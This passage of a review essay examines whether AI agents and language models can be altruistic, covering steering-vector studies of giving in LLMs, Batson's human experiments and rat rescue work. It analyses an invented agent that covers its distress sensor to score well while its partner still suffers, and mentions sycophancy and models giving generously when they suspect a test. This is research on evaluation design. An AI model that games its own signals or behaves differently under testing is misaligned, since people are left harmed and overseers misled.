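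The word "inherent" is also hard to defend, because every agent's prompt included a formula for the residents' collective reward. In the main experiment, the agent also had to explain its choice in terms of both its own reward and the collective one. An agent that raised the collective reward may have treated doing so as its task. Removing the collective reward from the prompt would show how much altruism remained.

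The sacrifices were also small. In a published example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent moved to a block where its own reward would be 0.96 instead of 0.98, and the total rose from 213.36 to 214.76. The agent gave up 0.02 and the others gained 1.42. Any agent that gives others' rewards more than about 1.4% of the weight it gives its own would find that worthwhile. At the next step its own reward rose to 1.00, which more than made up for the loss. Every resident gets the highest possible reward when every block is exactly half full, so a selfish agent that expected the others to cooperate would also have had a reason to make this move. The category of altruistic actions also includes moves that do not reduce the agent's own reward.

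The percentages may also be based on very few moves. Without the board, 53.8% of Gemini's moves were altruistic and 38.5% benefited both the agent and the group, which would match 7 and 5 moves out of 13.

### Finding the features behind giving

Behaviour alone fits too many explanations, so other researchers have examined models' internal activity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a sparse autoencoder. This separate network breaks the model's internal activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as sadness or the idea of a half.

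The researchers ran the dictator game with prompts that differed in one word, calling the model either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The generous persona gave away 49.1% of the money and the selfish one 22.1%. With no persona, the model gave away 46.4%, so most of the difference comes from telling it to be selfish.

To find the features behind this contrast, the researchers subtracted the model's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous prompt, layer by layer. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, and its score is

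A = δ · d

where δ is the difference between the two prompts and d is the feature's direction. The score is large when the difference lies mostly along that direction and zero when the feature plays no part in it. The researchers repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which used other sums of money, synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or different phrasing. They kept a feature only if it was among the strongest in its layer for every pair and always pointed the same way. From these they took the 2,048 with the highest average scores, or 0.024% of all the features.

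A feature could differ between the prompts without affecting the choice, so the researchers used activation patching, which copies a feature's value from one run of the model into another. They gave the model the generous prompt but set some of its features to their values under the selfish prompt. They had sorted the features by whether they were more active in multi-step reasoning problems or in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive.

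| Features set to their selfish values | Fall in giving under the generous prompt |
|---|---|
| 328 features more active in reasoning problems | 10.3 percentage points |
| 327 features more active in quick judgements | 1.0 |
| A similar number of the unclassified features, chosen at random | 0.6 |

The reasoning-related features alone account for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the personas. Patching in the opposite direction made the selfish persona more generous.

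The researchers then combined the classified features into a steering vector f and added it to the model's activity h while the model played without a persona:

h′ = h + α · f

A positive α pushes the model towards the generous pattern and a negative α towards the selfish one. The vector was also tested in games that were not used to build it. In one of these, the trust game, an investor sends money, which is tripled, and the recipient may return some. The model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it does not simply push numbers up or down.

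### Concern or an even split

This is good evidence that the features affect giving, but "altruism" may not be the best name for them. A positive α moved the model's choices in the dictator game towards an even split, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A preference for equal shares explains both results. Greater concern for the other player would give the model no obvious reason to demand more from them, or to reject a low offer and leave both players with nothing.

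The words that the features promote also fit this reading. The features that the researchers classed as related to fairness make words such as "split", "equal" and "50" more likely, and "50" is the answer when a model divides $100 evenly. Changing features related to strategy, including fairness and self-interest, had a large effect on allocations, while changing features related to positive or negative feeling had little. The classification is rough, since it depends on matching ten words per feature against a hand-made list. A simple control would be to ask the model to divide $100 between two accounts of its own. If the vector also moved that division towards 50, it would represent equal division whether or not anyone else benefited.

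Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a direction that is harder to explain as equal division. They collected Qwen 2.5-7B's responses to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping co-workers, with instructions to be altruistic or not. Their altruism vector was the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of response. Without steering, the model gave away $15 of $100 in the dictator game. With moderate steering, it gave away up to $55, and its explanations used the word "kind" about once per response instead of almost never.

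Steering in the opposite direction did not reliably make the model more selfish. Strong negative steering even increased its offers, so the model may not represent selfishness as the exact opposite of altruism.

Sun and Zhang also found that a model's words can be a poor guide to its choices. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could pay compensation, the strongest positive steering tripled the altruism score that a second model gave its responses, but raised the compensation by only 50%. When they steered the model towards forgiveness in a trust game, it sounded more forgiving but sent less money, explaining that small amounts were a careful way to rebuild trust.

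The vector for the model's own altruism was partly distinct from a vector for how altruistic it expected others to be. Self-other overlap fine-tuning would tend to reduce distinctions of this kind.

### A generous character or a motive

If changing a few hundred features changes how much a model gives in several games, the model is not just repeating a memorised answer to one prompt. But this result does not show what the features are for. The researchers found them by prompting the model to be generous or selfish, so the features represent at least how a generous or selfish person would decide.

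A novelist needs a representation of generosity to write a miser and a philanthropist, because he has to work out what each would do with $100. If a scientist could alter his idea of the philanthropist, the character would give away less money, but the novelist himself would be just as generous. Similarly, an experiment that changes a language model's features and measures how much it gives can't distinguish a generous motive from the portrayal of a generous character.

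Prompts and steering also seem to have similar effects. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a larger Llama model, across tasks on altruism, risk-taking and creativity. Steering usually changed behaviour more than a simple instruction to play a persona did, but its advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The altruism task measured whether the model accepted offers in the ultimatum game. Accepting a low offer benefits the proposer, but it also pays the responder more than refusing would, so acceptance could reflect either generosity or self-interest.

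One could object that the helpful assistant is itself a character, and that the model plays it nearly all the time. If that character reliably acted for the good of others, it might matter little in practice whether a separate motive lay behind it. The objection is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but only if the character is stable, meaning that the model gives others similar weight in different situations without being told to.

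### Newer models in different situations

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this stability in three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They assumed that a model gives its partner's money a weight of θ and its own a weight of 1 − θ, as the agents in Albarracin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma do, and allowed separate weights for inequality and environmental effects. Nobody sets θ in a language model, so they estimated it from the models' choices, while allowing for short-sighted planning, habit and random error.

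Abels and colleagues estimated θ from 15 preference tests that involve choices such as how to divide a sum. Ten of the tests were established, and they designed the other five. They also estimated θ from three games that involve a shared fund, a shared risk and a shared resource. In the tests, all three models weighted the partner's money about as much as their own, so θ was about 0.5. In the games, θ was close to zero.

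The difference affects how much a model would contribute to a shared fund. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.5 to that player and 0.9 to the partner. The player loses 0.5 overall and the partner gains 0.9. Ignoring inequality and the environment, contributing is worthwhile when 0.9θ exceeds 0.5(1 − θ), or when θ is above about 0.36. A model that acted on its test answers would contribute everything, while one with θ near zero would contribute nothing.

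The games may have given the models less reason to care about their partner's earnings. The partner was a program, and the prompt disclosed the rule it followed, such as always making the same choice or copying the model's last move. A model might reasonably give little weight to the earnings of a fixed rule, or treat the game as a score to maximise. Repeating the games with a human partner would help to separate these explanations from a real lack of concern. Whatever the explanation, the equal weights found in the preference tests poorly predict what these models do elsewhere.

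Abels and colleagues also gave the models personas. The average θ in the games was 0.05 when the instructions called for no concern for the partner and 0.93 when they called for complete concern. A few sentences in the prompt were therefore enough to make the models put nearly any weight on the partner's payoff.

Default behaviour also differs between models from the same company. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a game in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking 75% of a shared resource and leaving 25% for the other player. GPT-5.4-Nano, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B took the larger share almost every time at most of their decision points. GPT-5.1 always passed when the resource would be split evenly if neither player took it. If both would instead get nothing, it became likely to take only in the second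 half of the game. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have corrected its later models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. If so, some of GPT-5.1's apparent generosity was sycophancy, although GPT-5.4-Nano's smaller size could also explain the difference.

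## Whether an agent that relieves its own shared distress is altruistic

In the contagion and coupling designs, an agent helps because helping lowers a bad signal of its own. Egoists explain human kindness in the same way. *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025) retells a story in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave alms to a beggar and said that the gift eased his own distress at the beggar's distress. If that was the whole explanation, Hobbes helped the beggar only as a means of easing his own distress.

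Zhao and colleagues describe emotional empathy in almost the same terms. They say people who share another's emotion help in order "to alleviate the negative emotions they have empathically experienced", yet they class this helping as altruistic and not egoistic. They contrast it with helping for recognition, future cooperation or personal satisfaction, which they consider unstable because it stops working when circumstances change. But relief from one's own discomfort also benefits the helper and depends on circumstances.

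The objection is that the agent gains something by helping, and also that the partner matters to it only as the source of a signal. On this view, any other way of stopping the signal would serve the agent equally well, and an easier way would serve it better. If the partner suffered without triggering the signal, the agent would have no reason to help.

### Testing the egoist's explanation on people

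Egoists hold that all ultimate desires, the ones that do not serve some further desire, are self-interested. Hedonists are egoists who hold that the only ultimate desires are to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Opponents of egoism need only show that some people sometimes have an ultimate desire for someone else's good.

Evidence that helpers benefit from helping does not show whether they are altruistic. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) reply to an old argument that altruism is impossible because people are pleased when they get what they want, including when they want to help. The argument confuses the claim that reaching a goal always brings pleasure with the claim that pleasure is always the goal. Altruism is compatible with the first claim, since the pleasure may be a side effect.

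An observer can find out which of two goals is ultimate by watching what a person does when one becomes available without the other. In Batson and Shaw's example, Suzie is unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. When her father sends her two tickets, she invites John, which suggests that she was attentive to Frank because she wanted to go to the concert.

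According to Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern makes people want to relieve another person's need as an end in itself. Batson calls this concern "empathy", and it includes feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which includes feelings such as alarm, anxiety and being upset. The main rival is the aversive-arousal explanation, which Hobbes gave, that people help to stop the unpleasant feeling of seeing someone suffer.

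If Hobbes was right that people help others to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can easily walk away. In a 1981 experiment, students watched a recording of an actor, "Elaine", who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals. They believed that she was another student and that the broadcast was live. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the watching student to take her place. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

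| Students who agreed to take the shocks | Leaving was easy | Leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Students with little empathy behaved as an egoist would expect and mostly left when they could. Students with high empathy helped at about the same rate whether or not they could leave, although leaving carried no penalty and would have ended their exposure to Elaine's suffering.

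Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in several further experiments, with one exception. When they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those with high empathy helped less if they could leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is compatible with the hypothesis, because a person can have an ultimate desire to help and a stronger desire to avoid pain. That is reasonable, but it means that a failure to help when helping requires a large sacrifice cannot count against the hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from cases where the sacrifice is one people can bear.

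These results weaken the case that the contagion design is altruistic. When Zhao and colleagues' agent sees the colour red, the neurons that represent its own distress fire, and nothing in the network corresponds to tenderness or compassion for the other agent. In Batson's terms, this is personal distress. Batson and Shaw report that being able to escape easily reduced helping only among people who felt more personal distress than empathy.

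### Other benefits a helper might be after

The experiment with Elaine relies on the assumption that leaving the room ends the discomfort. But the students who felt most for Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her after they left, as someone would after leaving their own mother in grave distress. Helping would then have been their only way to get relief, and the results would fit egoism as well as altruism. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants believed they could put the person out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget easily.

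Batson and colleagues tested whether helpers want to avoid guilt. They offered people a chance to take a peer's shocks if they first passed a qualifying test. Some learned that most students failed the test, so they could volunteer, make little effort and blame the test. People with low empathy did worse when the test was hard than when it was easy, while people with high empathy did better. In another experiment, participants expected to help someone avoid shocks, but some lost the opportunity. Those with high empathy felt just as good when chance removed the threat to the other person as when they removed it themselves, whereas people who wanted credit for helping should have been disappointed.

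The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better. If so, they should help less when they expect something else to cheer them up. In two studies, Batson and colleagues found that they did not. Cialdini and a colleague had claimed that a similar experiment supported the mood explanation, but they admitted that their evidence was weak.

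Cialdini's later proposal is more relevant to artificial agents. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) argue that the conditions that produce empathy also lead people to see more of themselves in the other person. Helping that person would then be partly a way of helping oneself. In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from none to having the person stay for a week or more. They also indicated their "oneness" with the person by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and rating how readily they would use the word "we". Across three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers accounted for oneness.

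The participants in that first study only imagined helping, and Batson and colleagues found other faults in the method. In two experiments they designed to avoid these faults, empathy again contributed to helping. A more basic problem is that help would become self-interest only if the helpers believed that they and the other person were literally the same person, as a woman who saves for her old age believes that she will be the one who spends the money. Choosing a pair of overlapping circles expresses closeness or similarity, which people can feel towards someone they know to be a different person.

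Yoshida and Man's coupled agents raise the same question, because their formula adds the partner's drive to the agent's own as if the partner's hunger were a weaker hunger of the agent's. But these agents still distinguish the two bodies, since an agent that observes both energy levels chooses between eating food and passing it according to who is hungry. Self-other overlap fine-tuning comes closer to merging self and other, because it trains a model to process them alike. If it removed the distinction entirely, the resulting help would be neither altruistic nor egoistic, because both require the helper to tell self from other.

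Cialdini and colleagues also criticise the overall strategy of Batson's research. His experiments excluded fear of disapproval in one situation, guilt in another and sadness in a third. Different selfish motives may operate in different situations, so these results don't exclude egoism as a whole. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson similarly questioned whether such experiments could settle the debate, because a defender of egoism can always suggest another internal benefit that the latest experiment did not remove.

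Sober and Wilson argued that natural selection should favour parents who want their child's welfare directly, because a parent who cares for a child only to relieve his own distress will stop caring whenever the distress fails to arise. Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, find the evolutionary arguments on both sides unconvincing and are more hopeful about experiments in social psychology. Stich and Doris, writing later with two colleagues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judge Batson's findings impressive but not conclusive. One untested possibility is that participants feared punishment from a God who could see their supposedly secret choices. Another is that they had an ultimate desire to follow a moral principle or social norm, which would be neither egoistic nor altruistic.

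Researchers know every term in a small artificial agent's reward, an advantage Batson lacked with human subjects. A defender of egoism therefore cannot keep suggesting hidden benefits. A grid-world agent, for example, cannot be motivated by praise or divine punishment unless someone has given it a representation of them. This lets researchers concentrate on whether the agent's evaluation depends on its partner's condition or on its own reading of that condition.

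### A sensor that the agent can cover

An invented example shows how an agent can relieve its own distress without relieving its partner's. The agent has a sensor that reads its partner's distress, which is 0.6. The coupling weight is 0.5, so this lowers the agent's evaluation by 0.3. The agent can help, which removes the partner's distress but carries a penalty of 0.2. It can also cover the sensor, which carries a penalty of 0.05 and brings the reading to zero while the partner continues to suffer.

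| What the agent's evaluation counts | Gain from helping | Gain from covering the sensor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own distress signal | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 | Covers the sensor |
| The partner's predicted real distress | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | Helps |

Covering the sensor corresponds to leaving the room in the experiment with Elaine. If covering it lowered the agent's score by 0.25 instead of 0.05, the agent that scores its own signal would gain only 0.05 by doing so and would help instead. Both agents would then behave identically, like the students who could not easily leave.

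The problem of lingering thoughts also arises for agents. Suppose the agent remembers what it saw, so covering the sensor lowers its distress signal only to a level m. Covering then gains 0.5 × (0.6 − m) − 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 gained from helping whenever m is above 0.3. An agent that kept more than half of the shared distress in memory would therefore help even with an easy escape, although it was still only managing its own signal. To distinguish this from altruism, the experimenter would also have to let the agent erase the memory.

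Although its prediction is also a number inside itself, the agent in the bottom row evaluates the plan to cover the sensor differently. It uses its present model of the world to predict what will happen to the partner, and the model predicts that the partner will still be suffering behind the cover. This works only if the model represents the partner as continuing to exist when the agent isn't looking. If the agent had learned to treat a blank sensor as a calm partner, it would cover the sensor and predict that the partner was calm.

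### How the published designs compare

None of the contagion and coupling experiments gave an agent a sensor it could cover. The agents could only help or not help, so most of the results correspond to the condition in which leaving was hard. Zhao and colleagues came closest to offering an escape when they narrowed their agents' view in the snowdrift game, since an agent could then lose sight of a distressed neighbour by moving away. Fully empathic agents cleared fewer drifts with the narrower view, but the drop has too many possible causes to show that any agent was avoiding the sight of distress.

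The formulas still give some idea of what the agents would do. In Zhao and colleagues' design, the empathic reward comes from the agent's own neurons, which fire when it perceives the colour red. The agent would get the same rise in reward from no longer perceiving red as from rescuing its neighbour, so this design matches the top row of the table.

Yoshida and Man's experiments include both kinds of reward. In the version with direct access, the training program computes the partner's drive from the partner's true energy level. Covering the agent's sensor would not change that reward and would only make it harder for the agent to get. In the version with a learned decoder, the decoder's estimate of the partner's energy replaces the true value, so an agent could increase its reward through any trick that made its partner look well fed.

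Sanyal's agent plans ahead but scores only its own predicted internal state, which includes an estimate of its partner's energy. If the agent had an action that raised this estimate without feeding the partner, and its model predicted this effect, the planner would count the action as relief. When Sanyal gave the agent an incorrect signal about its partner, it stopped helping. This result alone does not show that the agent is egoistic, because an altruist who mistakenly believed that everyone was well would also not help. Giving the agent a way to produce the false signal itself would be a more informative test.

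Several designs from earlier in the programme match the bottom row better. Tong and colleagues compute the value of the other's position from the actual grid. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues reward their agent according to how valuable the state it leaves behind is to others. Albarracin and colleagues' agents come closest, because they calculate the partner's expected payoff when they choose.

Zhao and colleagues consider emotional contagion more promising than methods that estimate another agent's rewards or values. They argue that agents using the estimation methods struggle to separate their own emotional states from those of others, and so find it hard to put others first in a moral dilemma. The sensor example suggests the opposite ranking. Contagion turns the other's distress into the agent's own, which is what makes covering the sensor attractive. An agent that keeps a separate estimate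 of the other's condition can recognise that covering the sensor leaves that condition unchanged.

### What trains a motive and what it aims at

The main reply to the egoistic reading is that every learner is shaped by some reward. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want her brother to have a share, and may later leave him cake when nobody will know. Her desire is about her brother, even though praise produced it. If a history of reward made every motive selfish, no desire that people learn this way could be altruistic, and the debate about human altruism would be settled without experiments.

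Piccinini and Schulz's idea of non-classical altruism rests on the point that a selfish process can produce a desire about someone else's welfare. They count learning by reward, which even sea slugs do, as a selfish process because they think it evolved only to benefit the learner.

The reply works only if the trained agent has an aim that differs from the reward. It does not apply to Sanyal's agent, which was not trained with a reward. Sanyal wrote the scoring rule by hand, and the planner uses it to compare possible futures whenever the agent acts. The planner therefore aims to improve the agent's own predicted internal state.

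Zhao and colleagues' network, by contrast, produces the action that earlier rewards have strengthened, without comparing possible futures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Gęsiarz and Crockett describe a similar system in people, which repeats actions that were rewarded in the past without considering what they will lead to now. Help that comes from such a habit does not serve an ultimate desire, so it is neither egoistic nor altruistic. The objection that this agent helps in order to relieve itself is therefore accurate about its training, but the trained network helps neither for that purpose nor for the other's sake.

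This affects how researchers should interpret an agent's refusal to cover the sensor. If they added the cover only after training, an agent with a fixed habit would look altruistic, because it would keep helping without having learned what the cover does. If the cover were available during training and the agent tried it often enough, the agent would learn from the reward of 0.25 to stop helping.

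A more capable agent, which models both its partner and its own sensor, could learn to aim at lowering either the partner's distress or its own reading of that distress. As long as helping is the only way to lower the reading, the two fall together and both aims earn a gain of 0.10, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. To make the agent aim at the partner's condition, developers would have to train it in situations where the reading is wrong and calculate the reward from the partner's true state. In those situations, a reward calculated from the agent's own sensor would favour lowering the reading.

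### A welfare term or a disturbed regulator

Sanyal contrasts the coupled agent with one that has an explicit term for its partner's welfare:

J_welfare = J_self + β · U_partner

J_self is the score for the agent's own predicted internal state, U_partner is the partner's welfare, and β is a weight. Sanyal's agent uses only J_self, which the partner's distress affects by disturbing the agent's internal state. Sanyal considers this an advantage, since an agent with a welfare term helps only because somebody put helping into its objective. Sanyal's agent has to regulate its own state, and it helps when relieving its partner's distress becomes part of doing so.

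By the standards of the debate about human altruism, an agent has a stronger claim to altruism if its objective includes a separate term for its partner's welfare, because it then has something like an ultimate goal for another's good. An agent that helps in order to restore its own balance is more like Hobbes, who said that giving alms to a beggar also eased his own distress. Sanyal avoids this difficulty by not claiming that the agent is empathic or altruistic. It is harder to avoid for researchers who use coupling or contagion as a route to genuine concern.

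The two designs can produce the same choices while the agent's estimate of its partner's distress is accurate, which is why the difference between them seemed small in Sanyal's own tasks. The difference matters when the agent can alter the estimate. Lowering the estimate of distress improves J_self even if the partner is no better off, but it does not improve U_partner if that term depends on the partner's real condition. If a programmer calculated U_partner from the same sensor, the welfare term would offer no protection against this.

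Sanyal's worry about built-in helping also applies to coupling, since a designer connected the partner's distress to the agent's regulation and set the weight of that connection. But if a motive's origin does not determine what it is about, a designed motive could still be directed at another's good. Parents and teachers also try to instil kindness on purpose, and people do not usually dismiss the result for that reason.

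The agent with a welfare term uses its score to rank outcomes. A high score isn't one of those outcomes, unless its designers or its training have made the agent try to change the score itself. An egoist might object that the agent acts only to raise its own score, but this repeats the argument that all action is selfish because people are pleased when they get what they want.

An evaluation that refers directly to the partner also has a practical advantage. Sober and Wilson's argument about parents describes a real weakness in a machine, though it may not be convincing as an account of human evolution. An agent that helps only to relieve its own distress will stop helping when it fails to detect the partner's distress, whether because of a broken sensor, an unfamiliar expression or a habit of looking elsewhere. An agent whose goal is to relieve the partner's distress also needs to detect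 that distress, but its goal gives it a reason to repair the sensor.

The desire to be the one who helps is harder to classify. It refers both to oneself and to another person, and Stich, Doris and Roedder conclude from such cases that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague notions. In the debate about humans, Sober and Wilson used such desires to give an egoistic explanation of Batson's results, an explanation that May disputes in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (2011). These desires are easy to build into a machine by accident. If a hand-written reward is for performing a rescue, the agent gets it only by performing the rescue itself and would gain nothing if a bystander got there first. Zhao and colleagues' agent would get the same relief whoever ended the distress, so in this one respect its reward is closer to concern than a simple reward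 for rescuing would be.

### Whether concern has to be felt

Some philosophers would say that none of these agents could be altruistic, however their evaluations worked, because they feel nothing. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2021) that better engineering cannot give an AI the empathy that good medical care requires. A doctor's empathy involves being emotionally moved by what the patient is going through. In their view, a system without emotional experience can at best identify the patient's feelings and respond suitably.

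The argument is strong where the feeling is part of what people need. A patient who has had bad news may want someone to be sad with her. If a machine displays sadness it does not have, she doesn't get what she wanted, even if she never finds out. But the person in the vat needs someone to let him out, and sympathy helps him only if it leads to that.

On a functional account, a state counts as a goal because of what it does. Batson and Shaw give four features of a goal: the organism desires some change in the world it experiences, a force draws it towards that change, it looks for another route if a barrier blocks the direct one, and the force disappears once it reaches the goal. They define altruism as a motive whose ultimate goal is another's welfare. In their theory, the feeling of empathy causes this motive but is not part of its definition. They also accept that a person can have the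 motive without knowing it.

This allows for concern without much feeling. An exhausted father who gets up for the fourth time to feed a crying baby may feel nothing but tiredness. He goes because he wants the baby fed, and if his wife has already fed the baby, he can go back to bed. Most people would not say he had stopped caring about the baby.

Batson and Shaw's definition doesn't easily extend to machines. It refers to an organism's "experienced world", and they think that setting and seeking goals requires mental abilities found mainly in higher mammals. A defender of machine altruism has to argue that a planner can set and seek goals without experience. Sanyal's planner searches for another sequence of actions when one route is worse. An agent that scored its partner's real condition could also meet the other functional criteria by changing its plan when something blocked the way, accepting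 help from a bystander and stopping when its partner had recovered.

But these marks are not enough, because a heating system that keeps someone else's bedroom at 20 degrees might meet most of them. It has a target, works towards it, may switch to a backup heater and stops when the room is warm. It is not concerned for the sleeper, partly because it has no representation of her or of why warmth matters to her. If she had a fever, it would go on heating the room. The coupled agents have the same limitation. They respond to an energy level, which is good for the partner only because the designers defined it that way, and this would be true even if the agents had feelings. An agent would have a better claim to be aiming at its partner's good if it could discover that the partner had already eaten too much, or wanted to save the food for somebody else, and change its plan accordingly.

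Requiring felt experience also weakens the charge of egoism. Hobbes's explanation of his own kindness depends on distress being painful, but an agent that feels nothing has no suffering to escape. If motives require feeling, such an agent is neither altruistic nor selfish. Critics who call it selfish because it works to lower a number have accepted a functional account of motives, and on that account an agent that works to improve its partner's real condition could be altruistic.

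## Tests that could distinguish concern for others from other causes of helping

If an agent can count as altruistic by working to improve its partner's real condition, researchers need tests that show what the agent is working towards. A rescue alone doesn't show this, because it can have many other causes.

| Cause of the help | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut to the agent's own goal | A plain DQN smashes an occupied vat because the vat blocks its path | The agent also helps when helping lengthens its route |
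| An expected return | Frog frees Toad because the landscape scrolls only if both keep moving | The agent helps partners that can never do anything for it |
| A reward for the helping act | An agent earns points for each rescue it performs | The agent lets a bystander do the rescuing, and never endangers its partner in order to rescue it again |
| A response to a surface sign | An agent reacts to the colour red | The agent ignores a false sign and responds to a real need that has no sign |
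| Relief of the agent's own distress | An agent helps because shared distress lowers its reward | The agent helps even when it could end its own distress more cheaply |
| Imitation of text | A language model splits $100 evenly because advice columns recommend it | The model's choices follow the other's interests where the familiar answer would not serve them |
| Suspicion of a test | A model gives generously because it thinks someone is measuring generosity | The model gives as much when it has no reason to suspect a test |

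A rescue is weak evidence of concern for others if another cause would often have produced it anyway. On the direct path, Tong and colleagues' full agent frees the person in 99.8% of episodes, and a plain DQN with no empathy term does so in 98.7%. Seeing a rescue there multiplies the odds that the agent is the full agent rather than the plain DQN by only 1.01. In the C-shaped layout, the rates are 99.5% and 0.3%, so a rescue multiplies those odds by about 330. But this evidence only separates those two agents, since an agent with a hand-written reward for freeing people would also make the detour.

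### Rats that free their cagemates

Animal researchers have had the same problem with rats. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025) traces this work to studies in the 1960s of how rodents responded to another animal receiving electric shocks. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason instead put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube, which the free rat could open from outside. Over repeated sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions where the tube was empty or held a toy.

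The rats also opened the door when doing so released the cagemate into a separate space, where the two could not meet. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both tubes and usually left some of the chocolate for the cagemate. The three researchers concluded that empathy motivated the rats. Their controls match several rows of the table. The empty tube tests whether the rat is interested in the door itself, the separate space tests whether it helps in order to gain company, and the chocolate offers it a competing reward.

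Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that the rats wanted company. In their version of the experiment, rats were more willing to open the door when they could then meet the other rat than when the other rat came out into a separate chamber.

The order of training matters because a rat that learned to open a door when doing so brought it company may keep opening it out of habit. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) found that, after a series of trials with a trapped rat, free rats kept opening the box when it was empty. A convincing test would therefore prevent contact between the rats from the first training session.

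A rat may also fail to help because it has not worked out how the door opens. To address this, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the door and recorded how quickly they did so when the tube was empty or contained food. The rats later opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube, though food attracted them more strongly. Since they already knew how to open the door, the difference must come from what was inside, but they could still have opened it because they wanted company.

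Rats are also selective about whom they free. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats released both cagemates and strangers of their own strain, but released strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats fostered from birth by another strain helped strangers of the foster strain as adults. Interest in the door can't explain this selectivity, but either concern for the trapped rat or a desire for its company could.

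Mice may show rescue-like behaviour because the restraint tool interests them, according to the title of *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (2019). Similarly, an artificial agent could smash occupied vats because its training made smashing vats rewarding.

In the 2020 rat study, rats that had previously been restrained were no better at releasing others, probably because rats without that experience already did so well that there was little room to improve. A test of whether a helper's own experience matters therefore needs a task that inexperienced helpers often fail. Tong and colleagues' layouts, with rescue rates above 99%, would have the same problem if an agent that had never been stuck also did well.

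Researchers still disagree about why rats free their cagemates. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) asks whether a hungry rat that frees its cagemate before eating nearby chocolate is showing empathy or a selfish desire for contact. Researchers can remove any reward for company from an artificial agent's code and retrain it, but they can't do the same with a rat's liking for company.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

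Help that requires the agent to give something up and brings it nothing in return is the weakest of the six kinds of evidence considered here. It rules out a shortcut and an expected return as causes of the helping, provided the partner could never benefit the agent in return during training. An experimenter can also measure how much weight the agent puts on helping by increasing what it must give up until it stops. But the stopping point doesn't show whether the agent values the partner's condition, the act of rescue or the end of its own distress.

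Help is more informative when it requires unfamiliar means or meets an unfamiliar need. Suppose an agent has learned to free people from vats and, separately, to open gates for itself with a lever. The experimenter shuts a person behind a gate for the first time. An agent that has only learned to smash occupied vats has no reason to pull the lever, while an agent that wants the person to be free does. Preparatory training like that used by Blystad and colleagues would be useful here, because without it an agent that does nothing may simply not know how the lever works. To test an unfamiliar need, the experimenter could leave the person free but short of energy. An agent that values only freedom of movement would do nothing.

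These two tests would not detect an agent that responds to a sign of need rather than to the need itself. The experimenter has to vary the sign and the need separately to detect such an agent.

| | Partner in real need | Partner not in need |
|---|---|---|
| Distress sign present | Any responsive agent helps | Only an agent that follows the sign helps |
| Distress sign absent | Only an agent that tracks the need helps | Neither helps |

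The agent must have some evidence of its partner's condition besides the distress sign, such as a view of the hazard beside the partner. Otherwise even a concerned agent would make mistakes. The test should cover danger without a distress sign as well as false distress, because an agent could avoid every false alarm by helping less often. Zhao and colleagues tested false distress, but not whether their agent helps a partner in danger that does not turn red.

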